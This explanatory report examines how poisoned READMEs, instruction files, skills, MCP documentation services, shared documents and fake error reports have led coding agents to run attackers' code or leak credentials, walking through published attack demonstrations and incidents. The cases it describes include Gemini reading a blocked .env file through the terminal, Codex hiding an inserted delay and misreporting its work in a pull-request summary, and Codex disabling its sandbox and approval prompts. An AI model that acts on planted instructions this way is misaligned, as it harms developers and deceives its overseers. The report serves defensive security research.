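# Can coding agents be compromised by poisoned documentation and made to run an attacker's code?

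## What does a coding agent do with the documentation it reads?

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands, whether in a code editor, in a terminal or on a cloud server. Widely used examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers give these agents jobs such as fixing a failing test or getting an unfamiliar project to run. An agent needs the same documentation for these jobs as a person would, such as the project's README file, a setup guide or a library's manual. Strangers write much of this documentation. Poisoned documentation is documentation that an attacker has written or altered to steer the agents that read it. Because a coding agent often works with the developer's own permissions, an attacker who succeeds may get code of their choosing to run on the developer's machine.

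### The agent loop

The language model in a coding agent only produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, does everything that touches the computer. It gives the model a list of tools it may request, carries out the requests, and assembles the text that the model receives, called the context.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for OpenAI's agent. The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, the tool list, notes on permissions and the current folder, any standing instructions, and finally the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for one request and ends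 when the model returns a message with no tool call.

In Bolin's worked example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README. The model's first tool call prints the README, and the harness appends the output to the prompt. The output begins with an install command. The user didn't type any of this text, but it stays in the prompt with their request from then on.

Documentation the agent reads also stays in the conversation, so an instruction planted in it can take effect at a later step. As the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, models keep no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time. A README that the agent opened in the first minute therefore goes back to the model at every later step, until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a summary.

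How much a tool call can do depends on the harness. According to Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run "any command you could run" in the terminal, and a permission mode determines which commands it runs without asking first. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) use the term "ambient authority" for the common arrangement where naming a file or command is enough to act on it.

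### What enters the context, and who can alter it

Bouras and colleagues count only the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted. They treat project files and command output as untrusted because other people may have written them. The table starts from their list and adds sources that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, found when they took apart eight coding agents.

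| Text | How it reaches the model | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| README and setup guides | The agent opens them when a task calls for it | The project's owner and anyone whose changes the project accepts |
| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The harness loads them automatically | The same people |
| Skills | A short description loads first, the rest when the agent uses the skill | The skill's author, and the owner of any page the skill points to |
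| Source code, comments, file names | The agent opens files; some harnesses always include the list of names | Contributors, and authors of third-party code inside the project |
| Web pages, online manuals, bug reports | A search or fetch tool returns them | The site's owner; for bug reports, often any member of the public |
| Tool descriptions and replies from MCP servers | The harness adds them to the context | The server's operator, and authors of the content it passes on |
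| Command output | The harness appends it after each command | Whoever wrote the program that ran |

Instruction files have the most direct effect on what an agent does. They hold standing instructions for a project, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, according to its website. The sample files there consist largely of commands for installing packages and running tests. The site says that an agent will try to run the checks a file lists, and that explicit requests from the user override the file. The override helps only if the user has given a relevant instruction, and a user who asks for a working setup usually hasn't said which commands to avoid. All eight agents that Lee and colleagues examined kept such files in the project folder, and seven of them put the contents into the prompt without notifying the user.

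A skill is a packaged set of written instructions and examples for one kind of task. In the format that *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) describes, a skill must have a main instruction file and may also include scripts and reference documents. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) reports that agents fetch skills from open platforms while they work, with no integrity check before the content enters the context. Even an honest author's skill can be unsafe, because it may send the agent to untrusted instructions stored elsewhere. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, did this. Users had installed those skills 6.7 million times.

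MCP servers use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, to supply an agent with tools or content, such as an up-to-date library manual. *SkillGate* (2026) distinguishes replies that carry tool results, documents or ready-made prompt templates; the text of all of them ends up in the context. The protocol treats such a reply as data, but the model may act on it as an instruction. The tools can also fall outside the harness's protections. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which enforces limits on what a running process can touch, covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

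### Instructions and data in one stream

Indirect prompt injection means steering a model through text it reads while working rather than through the user's request. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when most people assumed the attacker would be the person typing. They demonstrated it on Bing's chat service and on code-completion engines, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

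The comparison with SQL injection has a limit, which David C explained in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the value to the database engine in a form that it can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and values. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as numbers, and predicts the next token. If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden an order in the CV to approve it, both instructions reach the model as the same kind of input. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised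 queries prevent SQL injection.

Harnesses and model providers label the parts of the sequence. In Codex, every item in the first prompt has a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, with system text at the top, then the developer's, then the user's. But these labels are themselves tokens in the sequence, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source of a passage largely from how it sounds, even when that conflicts with the label. Labels can also give text more weight than it should have. Codex gathers standing instructions from several places and inserts them under the role "user", the same role as the user's request.

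Documentation blurs the division further, because a setup guide consists of instructions, and a developer who asks for an installation wants the agent to follow them. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that install software from README files. They found that the agents treat these files, including the links in them, as trusted guidance for the task.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

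This research usually assumes an attacker who can do little more than put text where an agent will find it. Kao and colleagues assume the attacker can publish or modify files but cannot control or observe the agent while it runs. They describe three ways to plant the text. The attacker can publish their own project and promote it on developer forums. They can submit a pull request, a proposed change, to a popular project and hope the reviewers overlook a few lines of documentation. Or they can alter the manual of a widely used library, where the planted text may be several links away from the file the agent opens first.

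*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a survey of 78 studies, ranks attackers by what they can do. The weakest can place content in public projects, bug reports and web pages. A stronger attacker can also publish skills and MCP servers, and the strongest can interfere with network traffic as well. Even the strongest attacker cannot rewrite the agent's system prompt, intercept what the user types, or reach the user's machine except through what the agent exposes.

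Lee and colleagues consider one better-placed attacker, who controls files inside the project the developer has open. They concede that control of the whole project is a strong assumption, because a malicious project can trigger harmful actions in an ordinary editor without an agent. An attacker who controls only a single third-party module in a legitimate project needs less access and can still get text to the model.

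All of these attackers write the text in advance, without knowing which agent will read it, what the user will have asked for, or whether the harness will stop for approval.

### One harmless request, step by step

Suppose a developer has downloaded a project and types only "set up this project".

1. The harness loads the instruction file, if the project has one, and in some agents the list of file names. Outsiders' text can be in the prompt before the developer's request is.
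2. The model proposes opening the README, and the harness returns the contents. The README's authors now have text in the context.
3. The README links to a longer guide on a website, and the agent fetches it. The owner of that site has text in the context too.
4. The model proposes an install command, typically the one in the documentation. The command fixes the names of the packages and sometimes also the package index, the server from which the installer fetches them. An outsider may have made both choices, but no outsider's program has run yet.
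5. The harness runs the command. The installer works out which further packages it needs and downloads them all. This is where outsiders' code arrives, and any install-time code among it runs before anyone has used the package.
6. The installer's messages go back to the model, and with them any text that a package's author arranged to have printed.
7. The model proposes running the project's tests to confirm that the setup works. The tests execute code from the project and from the new packages, and their output returns to the model as yet more text.

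The text in steps 1 to 4 and the code in step 5 are separate entry points, even when one attacker uses both. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) includes a test in which the README has a legitimate reason to add a second package index, because only that index holds a package the project needs. The same index also offers an altered copy of a common testing tool under a higher version number, so the installer picks that copy, even though the developer never chose it. An honest README can also name a package that someone has since corrupted. A person who typed the install command by hand would then be compromised just as the agent would, even though nobody had injected anything into a model.

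### Four stages of compromise

An attack through poisoned documentation has four stages, and reports of "successful" attacks differ in which stage the attack reached. First, the agent accepts the text, meaning that the model treats it as guidance and proposes an action based on it. Second, the agent changes a file, such as a source file, a list of required packages or its own settings. Third, the attacker's code runs, either as a single command or as a program inside a package. Fourth, the attack does harm, such as stealing a key, deleting a folder or creating a lasting way back into the machine.

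An attack doesn't have to go through all of these steps. An agent that accepts an install command can run code without first editing the project. Bouras and colleagues describe an attack that does depend on an edit. A planted test file prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has been replaced and that the build needs the new value in a certain source file. If the agent makes the edit and the developer commits it, the attacker can forge login tokens for the finished software. The harm occurs later and elsewhere, without any further command on the developer's machine.

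Studies also stop at different stages. Kao and colleagues count the theft of a private file, which is harm. Bouras and colleagues count whether the agent carried out the injected action, regardless of the consequences. Lee and colleagues tested eight agents and got arbitrary commands to run in five, but took data from anywhere on the machine in only four. A test that ends when the model proposes a command measures only acceptance, because the harness could still block the command. Tests that run a harmless marker program show that code runs, but not that an attacker could get a stolen key past any network limits in place.

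## Which tests have turned documentation into running code?

Several teams have demonstrated this attack since 2025, and in most of their tests the agent either ran an attacker's code or gave away the developer's secrets. All the cases here are researchers' demonstrations. Most of the teams published one successful attack and didn't report how many attempts failed, so their results show that the attack can work, but not how often. Most also sell security products or services, which gives them a reason to present the risk as large.

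### In a repository

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 25 June 2026) describes an attack on Claude Code. Hall and Engelbrecht work for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, which also sells a scanner. The attacker controls a public repository and needs no other access to the victim.

The repository's setup notes list two ordinary steps, installing the required packages and then initialising the tool. The developer gives Claude Code the link and asks it to get the project running. Claude Code installs the packages and tries to use the tool, but the package fails to start and prints an error message that names the initialisation command. Claude Code runs that command, as most people would. The command starts a shell script, which looks up a text record the attacker controls in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory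 of addresses, and executes whatever the record contains.

In the test, the record opened a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's server that lets the attacker type commands on the machine. The developer saw two lines of routine progress messages. The attack therefore reached the third stage of compromise, running code, and the code ran under the developer's own account. Hall and Engelbrecht list what an attacker could do next, such as copying cloud keys or installing lasting access, but they don't report doing any of these things.

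None of the text in the repository addresses an AI, and a developer who followed the same notes by hand would be compromised too. But a person might open the script before running it, or wonder why a setup step needs a DNS lookup, whereas Claude Code went straight from the error to the suggested fix.

Hall and Engelbrecht write that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. These claims go further than their evidence, which includes no tests against scanners. The final commands are absent from the repository, and the attacker can change them after a review by editing one DNS record. But the repository does contain the script that executes the record's contents. A reviewer or scanner could flag that script for running text from the internet, even without knowing what the text will be.

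They also don't give the Claude model, the number of attempts or the permission settings. They write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command, which could mean that no approval prompt appeared, or that one appeared for an initialisation command that looked harmless. Neither their post nor Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* includes a reply from Anthropic. 0DIN proposes that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts download.

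*Exploit Brief*, from the AI Now Institute, which doesn't sell defences, describes how a README led Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) to run an attacker's program during a security review.

### In documentation services

A developer who never opens a stranger's repository may still use a service that collects documentation from many authors and passes it to agents. One such service is Context7, an MCP server operated by Upstash. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, researchers at Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found a flaw in Context7 that they named ContextCrush. The server had around 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads at the time.

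Context7 let the maintainers of a library add "Custom Rules", advice to AI assistants on how to interpret the library's documentation. Noma's researchers found that the service delivered these rules to agents exactly as written. An attacker could register a new library with a GitHub account, put instructions in the rules and wait for a developer's agent to look the library up. The agent would then receive the instructions with the genuine documentation, through a server the developer had chosen to trust.

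In Noma's test, a poisoned entry led the assistant to search for .env files, where developers commonly keep passwords and keys, and send their contents to a repository the attacker controlled. The assistant then deleted local files as a supposed cleanup. The developer had only asked about a library, yet the attack reached the fourth stage, actual harm. Infosecurity Magazine names Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf as agents that use Context7, but does not identify the agent in the test.

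The attack works only if the agent looks up the attacker's library, and Upstash had already tried to make that less likely. Its *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (December 2025) described a reputation score meant to steer agents away from copies of well-known libraries. The score was based on factors such as the age of the organisation behind a library, its GitHub stars and its followers. Noma's researchers replied, in effect, that attackers can manipulate popularity and reputation signals.

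Upstash knew about the general danger more than two months before Noma's report. It had also built a model to scan each piece of documentation for prompt injection before storing it. If Noma's finding is right, the custom rules, a smaller feature, reached agents without going through this scan.

Noma reported the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that sanitises the rules. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack. In *Quality and Safety in Context7*, Shannon, an engineer on the product, describes the service's defences as a two-pass check for injected instructions, with a separate version for skills, but gives no figures for how many attacks the checks miss.

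The flaw received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities only on 18 August 2026, almost six months after the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, covers Context7 up to version 2.1.2. It lists the severity as 6.4 out of 10, or "medium", whereas Infosecurity Magazine had called the flaw critical. The score comes from the security company VulnCheck, and NVD has not added its own assessment. The rating is lower partly because VulnCheck assumed no damage to the Context7 server itself and took into account that the attacker needs an account and that a user has to make a request. VulnCheck did assume high damage to the systems connected to the server. Its *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* credits the discovery to Eli Ainhorn of Noma.

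Mickey Shmueli tested a similar service, Context Hub, between 20 and 23 March 2026. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had introduced Context Hub as a place where coding agents could share what they learn, and it offered more than 1,000 documents about programming interfaces. Contributors propose documents as pull requests, the maintainers accept them, and agents fetch them through an MCP server. Shmueli found no content filtering at any step. He reported the test in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, where he discloses that he develops LAP, an open-source alternative to Context Hub.

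Shmueli wrote two poisoned guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for the payment page Stripe Checkout. Each guide presented an invented package as a normal requirement, in the installation steps and in the sample code. Each also told the agent to add a rule to the project's CLAUDE.md file that made the package compulsory. He had checked that neither package existed on PyPI. He served the guides from his own disk through Context Hub's software and never uploaded them to the public registry.

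He then had Claude Code build a small project from each guide in an isolated container. He used three Claude models at four levels of reasoning effort and ran every combination ten times with each guide, for 240 runs. After each run, a script searched the project's files for the exact name of the invented package. The table shows the combined results for both guides.

| Model | Fake package in the dependency list and code | Fake package in CLAUDE.md | Warning in the reply to the user |
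|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 runs | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

Haiku, the smallest of the three, wrote the package into the project every time and never mentioned a concern. Sonnet warned the user in almost half of its runs, but in some runs it both called the package suspicious and added it. Sonnet added the package to the dependency list less often with more reasoning effort, in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower levels and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones.

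Opus never added the package to the code. It did change CLAUDE.md 15 times, all with the Stripe guide, listing the package as a project dependency without installing it. Greater effort brought no clear improvement. Opus made the change 1 time in ten at the lowest effort level, and 4, 6 and 4 times in ten at the successively higher levels. Shmueli suggests that an extra package seems more plausible beside a product as widely used as Stripe, but he cautions that the two guides differ in structure, so the comparison isn't controlled.

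The set-up probably raised these rates. Shmueli used the system prompt to instruct the agent always to consult Context Hub before writing code and to follow the setup steps in the documentation, and he repeated in his requests that it should use the guide. Some developers give such instructions, but we can't infer from these figures how Claude Code would treat the same guide if it found it in a search.

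This test ended at the second stage, with a fake dependency written to a file. No attacker's code ran, because the packages didn't exist and nobody installed them. Shmueli argues that if an attacker had registered the name, a developer's next routine installation would run install-time code, but he didn't test this. He also didn't test whether the attack spreads to other developers, since he used no second developer and reset the project folder between runs. He labels that spread "proven" because teams commit CLAUDE.md to their shared repository. He did show that the agent will write the rule that later sessions would read.

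Context Hub's maintainers gave no public reply to earlier reports of the problem. Someone had filed a detailed vulnerability report on 12 March 2026, which the project assigned to a team member but left unanswered. Three proposed security fixes were also waiting for review, while the maintainers accepted documentation within hours. Shmueli, who found no security contact or disclosure policy in the project, took this as a reason not to submit his own findings.

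### In a shared document

Companies often keep their specifications in shared online documents, which a developer may regard as safer than a public repository. Lakera, which sells a filter for the inputs and outputs of AI systems, showed in an undated post how an outsider can add a document to the ones a developer sees. Google Docs lets anyone share a document with another user without notifying them. The document then appears in the recipient's searches, including an agent's searches through an MCP server for Google Docs.

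In Lakera's test, an attacker shares many documents with titles such as "Technical Requirements" or "Meeting Notes". The victim, who has connected Cursor to a Google Docs server, asks it to find the latest requirements. Cursor retrieves one of the attacker's documents, follows the instructions inside, downloads a Python script from a public code-sharing page and runs it. Because all the documents point to the same script, the attacker can change the code that runs by editing one page.

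In the demonstration, the script collected cloud keys, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), Git credentials and the Google Docs server's tokens. It also changed the startup files of the victim's terminal so that each new session connected back to the attacker. The attack therefore reached the fourth stage, achieving both theft and lasting access.

Lakera calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim neither opened the document nor approved the script. By default, Cursor asks before it runs any terminal command, but the victim had earlier put Python on the allow-list, the list of commands that Cursor runs without asking. An entry for Python covers every Python program, so the permission the victim had given for their own scripts also applied to the attacker's. Lakera argues that developers commonly add such entries because they get tired of approving commands, but it gives no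 figure for how many do.

The attack also depends on Cursor picking the attacker's document from the search results. Lakera argues that an attacker can get around this by sending documents to a whole organisation and waiting. That seems plausible for vague requests, but a company with many genuine specifications might be harder to attack this way. Lakera doesn't report how often Cursor chose the wrong document.

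The post includes no reply from Google or Cursor's maker. Lakera doesn't call the problem a bug that either company could patch, because the document sharing, the MCP server and the allow-list all worked as designed. It advises users to leave Python and similar interpreters off the allow-list, and administrators to accept shared documents only from domains they trust.

### On a web page

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with built-in agents, in November 2025. Within days, the security company PromptArmor had used a poisoned guide to make it act against its user. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a developer who wants to connect an application to a business system from Oracle, finds an integration guide online, and gives Antigravity its address. The guide contains an instruction, halfway down the page in one-point type, to gather code and credentials from the project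 and pass them to an invented tool that supposedly helps with the integration.

Gemini, the model in Antigravity, followed it. Two protections stood in the way, and neither held:

- Antigravity's default settings stopped the agent from opening files that the developer had excluded from version control, among them the .env file with the credentials. The restriction covered only the agent's file-reading tool. Gemini printed the file with a terminal command instead.
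- Antigravity limits the sites that its browser agent may visit. The default list of permitted sites included a public service on which anyone can create an address and watch the requests that arrive. Gemini put the stolen data into a web address on that service, and the browser agent opened it.

The attack reached the fourth stage without a program from the attacker, who supplied only the goal and the destination. Gemini wrote the commands. The victim had turned on the browser tools and accepted the settings Antigravity recommends at first start, which let the agent decide when to ask for approval. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, reports three other ways to extract data that didn't need the browser tools.

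Two months after the launch, the security-testing firm CovertSwarm got Antigravity to run a command. In *When Your IDE Becomes An Insider*, the user asked Antigravity in two words to read a source file. A comment in that file referred to a document in the same project, which contained the instruction to run the command. The command opened the calculator, a harmless program that testers customarily use to show that an attacker could have started something else. In a second test, CovertSwarm put its instructions in the documentation of a library on GitHub. A developer who asked Antigravity to explain the library lost the contents of their .env file.

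Google mostly responded by warning users. Antigravity displays a notice about the risk of data theft when someone first opens it, and Google set up a page of known issues. PromptArmor didn't report its findings to Google before publishing, saying that the company had already indicated that it knew of such risks. Some of the flaws were older than Antigravity, which Google built on code licensed from another editor, Windsurf. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red, reports that problems its author had disclosed to Windsurf in May 2025 were also in Google's version. Disclosure and warnings had not solved the problem by the following summer. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026), published by 0DIN on 17 June, describes another chain in which a web page caused Antigravity to leak data.

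### In an error report

Text outside documentation can also pass for official guidance. Sentry collects error reports from running software, and many websites expose a key that lets any visitor's browser submit one. In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026), the attacker uses such a key to submit a fake error with a "Resolution" section that looks like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks an agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs a package that the attacker controls.

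Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, reported a success rate of 85% in controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. The 2,388 organisations it counted as exposed had usable public keys, but their agents had not necessarily run any planted code. Tenet also describes more than 100 agents acting on its fake error reports "in controlled testing", while SC Media reports in *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. If SC Media is right, part of the experiment took place on other companies' working systems.

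Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one string. Sentry has a point, because its service accepts reports from software that outsiders run, and it can't easily tell an invented crash from a real one. But an attacker can get around the filter by changing the wording.

### In an instruction file

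In NVIDIA's test of Codex, the attacker's code runs first and then writes the poisoned text, the reverse of the usual order. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. NVIDIA published the account on 20 April 2026 as *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which recommends two of NVIDIA's own tools among the remedies.

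The team wrote a small Go program that prints "Hello, World!" and a malicious library that the program uses. A developer asks Codex to change the greeting, and it starts the task in a fresh, isolated environment. When the library runs during the build, it checks for a setting that exists only in Codex's environment. On an ordinary computer the library does nothing unusual, but if it finds the setting, it writes an AGENTS.md file into the project.

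The planted file contained instructions for Codex to insert a five-minute delay into the program, ignore the user's request, and describe its work as if it had done what the user asked. Codex complied. It also added a code comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and the summary of the resulting pull request omitted it. The delay stands in for something worse, such as a hidden weakness in a login check.

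OpenAI said on 19 August 2025 that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, and for the example in the test it largely is. The malicious library already runs inside Codex's environment, and it would also run wherever the developer later used the program, because the program depends on it. It could pause for five minutes there without an agent's help.

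The instruction file still gives the attacker three advantages. First, Codex had no internet access in the test, so the library had no obvious way to send anything out of the isolated environment, but a pull request normally leaves it. This one was presented as the agent's own work, with a summary that matched the user's request. Second, the altered source code would remain after the developer had found and removed the library. Third, a model can adapt a general instruction to whatever code it finds, which is harder for a fixed program to do. In July 2025, NVIDIA raised with OpenAI both the adaptability of such attacks and the limits of checking changes by hand.

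However, the concealment was weaker than NVIDIA suggests. The delay and the comment to summarisers are plainly visible in the changed code, and the altered program that NVIDIA published still prints "Hello, World!". Anyone who read the change or ran the program would notice that something was wrong. The attack deceives developers who accept pull requests based on their summaries, a practice that may become more common as agents write more of the code.

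OpenAI has since moved some way towards NVIDIA's view. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, other researchers presented a separate attack on Codex through writable AGENTS.md files. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, OpenAI responded by hardening its repository workflows and documenting AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. These changes don't contradict OpenAI's claim that a malicious dependency is dangerous by itself.

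### The tests compared

| Test and agent | Source of the text | What the user did | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Engelbrecht: Claude Code | Setup notes and an error message in a public repository | Asked the agent to get the project running | Code ran and gave the attacker a shell |
| Noma's ContextCrush: agent not named | A library owner's rules in Context7 | Asked about the attacker's library | Harm: credentials stolen, files deleted |
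| Shmueli's Context Hub test: Claude Code | A guide in a shared collection | Asked the agent to follow the guide | Files changed; no attacker's code ran |
| Lakera: Cursor | A Google document shared by a stranger | Asked for a specification, having earlier let Python run without approval | Harm: credentials stolen, lasting access |
| PromptArmor: Antigravity | Hidden text in an online integration guide | Gave the agent the guide's address, with browser tools on and default approval settings | Harm: credentials and code stolen, without an attacker's program |
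| CovertSwarm: Antigravity | A document in the project; a library's documentation on GitHub | Asked the agent to read a file or explain the library | A harmless command ran in one test; credentials left the machine in the other |
| Tenet Security: Claude Code, Cursor, Codex | A fake error report in Sentry | Asked the agent to fix open errors | Code ran |
| NVIDIA: Codex | An AGENTS.md file written by a malicious library | Asked for a small edit in a project that already used the library | The library's code ran first; the agent then changed the source code |

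## Has it happened outside researchers' tests?

At least one attacker appears to have tried it. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported finding a poisoned AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. The company said a coding agent had read the file and tried to install malware, but Forever's software stopped it. Several other attacks in 2025 and 2026 also involved coding agents, but most used an ordinary malicious program and didn't require persuading a model. ContextCrush, the flaw in Context7, was not known to have been exploited when Noma disclosed it.

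### The function-color case

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, begins with an alert that a customer's agent was about to install a package called function-color from npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Security companies already knew the package was malicious, and blocking such packages is routine. Weizman and Samet looked further because the instruction to install it came from a file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

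The file read like a set of engineering guidelines, with an instruction near the end to install the package. At 13 KB, it was long for such a file. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the length and dull tone helped the attack succeed, because the agent refuses a short request to install the same package.

Forever says it stopped the installation before any code ran, so the attack on the customer's machine reached at least the first stage, acceptance. It may also have reached the second, because in Forever's later reproduction Codex changed its own settings before it installed anything.

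Nobody knows how the file got into the folder. Forever's explanation is that a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose its name and contents. When the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they showed a download notification, while Brave asked first (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). This shows that the route works, but not whether anyone used it against this customer. The file could also have arrived in a more ordinary way, such as inside a larger download.

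The attack works only if someone starts an agent in the Downloads folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. Forever therefore goes too far in telling security managers that nobody has to click anything or make a mistake for the attack to work.

It is also unclear what the package would have done. David reports that function-color belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a macOS program launcher. The attacker may have made a mistake, or reused a package without checking that it suited the target.

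The only source for this case is Forever, a company with something to sell. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) calls Forever's post partly advertising and notes that nobody has independently checked its figures. In Forever's favour, it published the awkward facts, including that it couldn't trace the file, and told readers they could protect themselves without buying anything.

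### What Forever reproduced afterwards

Forever's success rates come from its own later tests and don't describe what happened to the customer. To test Codex, Weizman and Samet put the attacker's file, unchanged, into an isolated virtual machine and gave Codex an unrelated task. Before starting it, Codex added an MCP server to its settings. The server's start command installed function-color. Codex also started a second session of itself with approval prompts and the sandbox switched off. David writes that the file told Codex to do this, while KIberblick reports that Codex did so after its sandbox had blocked network access.

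Codex ran the planted code in more than 90% of attempts. In most of them, the code was a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. Weizman and Samet ran the real package only once. The changed settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

The often-quoted figure of about 50% for Claude Code comes from a different attack, which Forever wrote itself. Weizman and Samet created a CLAUDE.md file with instructions to save a small settings change, supposedly for a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests to a server they controlled instead of to Anthropic. Each request carries the user's login token. When they replayed a captured token, Anthropic's service treated them as the user, so they had taken over the account without running any code on the machine.

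The next time Claude Code started in that folder, the attacker's server could pose as the model and tell it to run commands with the sandbox off. Weizman and Samet got code to run in the same session in about a fifth of tests, by having Claude Code start a helper agent that immediately connected through their server. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a settings change and often refuses a suspicious one. They found it much harder to fool than Codex, but the two percentages can't be used to rank the agents because the files and goals were different.

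One planted file may now affect both products. KIberblick reports that since September 2026 Claude Code has read AGENTS.md wherever there is no CLAUDE.md, including in the folders above the one where it starts. An AGENTS.md file in Downloads would then also affect a session started in a subfolder.

### Did the text come first, or the malware?

News reports often group the function-color case with any attack that involves a coding agent. But an agent that reads an attacker's text and runs code because of it is a different problem from ordinary malware that uses an agent already installed, and different defences could have helped in each case. A more sceptical model might have refused the instructions in the Downloads folder, but it can't do much about a malicious program that is already running with the user's permissions.

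The compromise of Nx, a tool for building software, in August 2025 was a malware attack. In a press release, the security company Endor Labs (2026) describes it as one of several attacks that came through open-source packages, and says the attackers used the Claude and Gemini command-line agents to steal developers' secrets. The attackers presumably gave those agents written instructions, but a corrupted package had already given the attackers access to the machine.

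The npm worm SANDWORM_MODE, malware that spreads by itself, followed the same order. Endor Labs traced the infection to a package with a misspelled name, suport-color. Once a developer's program loaded the package, hidden code collected credentials, spread the worm to other packages and tampered with the developer's AI tools.

Much of this malware doesn't need an agent. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, analysed a fake release of the Bitwarden password manager's command-line tool that stole credentials and then infected every npm package the victim could publish. Even when attackers want something that belongs to an agent, stealing it directly can be simpler than tricking the agent into handing it over. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads linked to malicious npm supply chain attack* describes a package that posed as an interface for Codex and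 copied users' login tokens. It obtained the same kind of data as Forever's attack on Claude Code without planting instructions for a model to follow.

### Worms that plant agent settings

Miasma, a worm that spread in June 2026, is harder to classify. On 3 June it published 57 malicious packages on npm and pushed changes directly to projects on GitHub. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* examined the GitHub attack, in which an attacker added a commit to mantine-datatable and four related projects. The commit was labelled as a routine dependency update but updated no dependencies. It added a 4.3 MB program and set five developer tools, including Claude Code, to start it automatically.

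It did this with start-up hooks. A hook is a setting that makes the harness run a given command at a given moment, such as when a session opens. The harness runs the command directly, so the model never processes it and can't refuse it. Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* lists thirteen coding tools whose configuration the worm tries to change on an infected computer. By the sorting test, these hooks are ordinary malware, even though the victim may only have opened a project in a coding agent.

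The incident at Microsoft's durabletask project appears to have worked the same way. Antunovic's *Miasma Worm* reports that attackers used a contributor's compromised account to push one malicious commit on 5 June, and that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours. We can't tell from that number how many repositories were infected or how many developers lost credentials. Antunovic writes that opening the repository in an AI coding tool triggered the attack, without the developer having to install a package.

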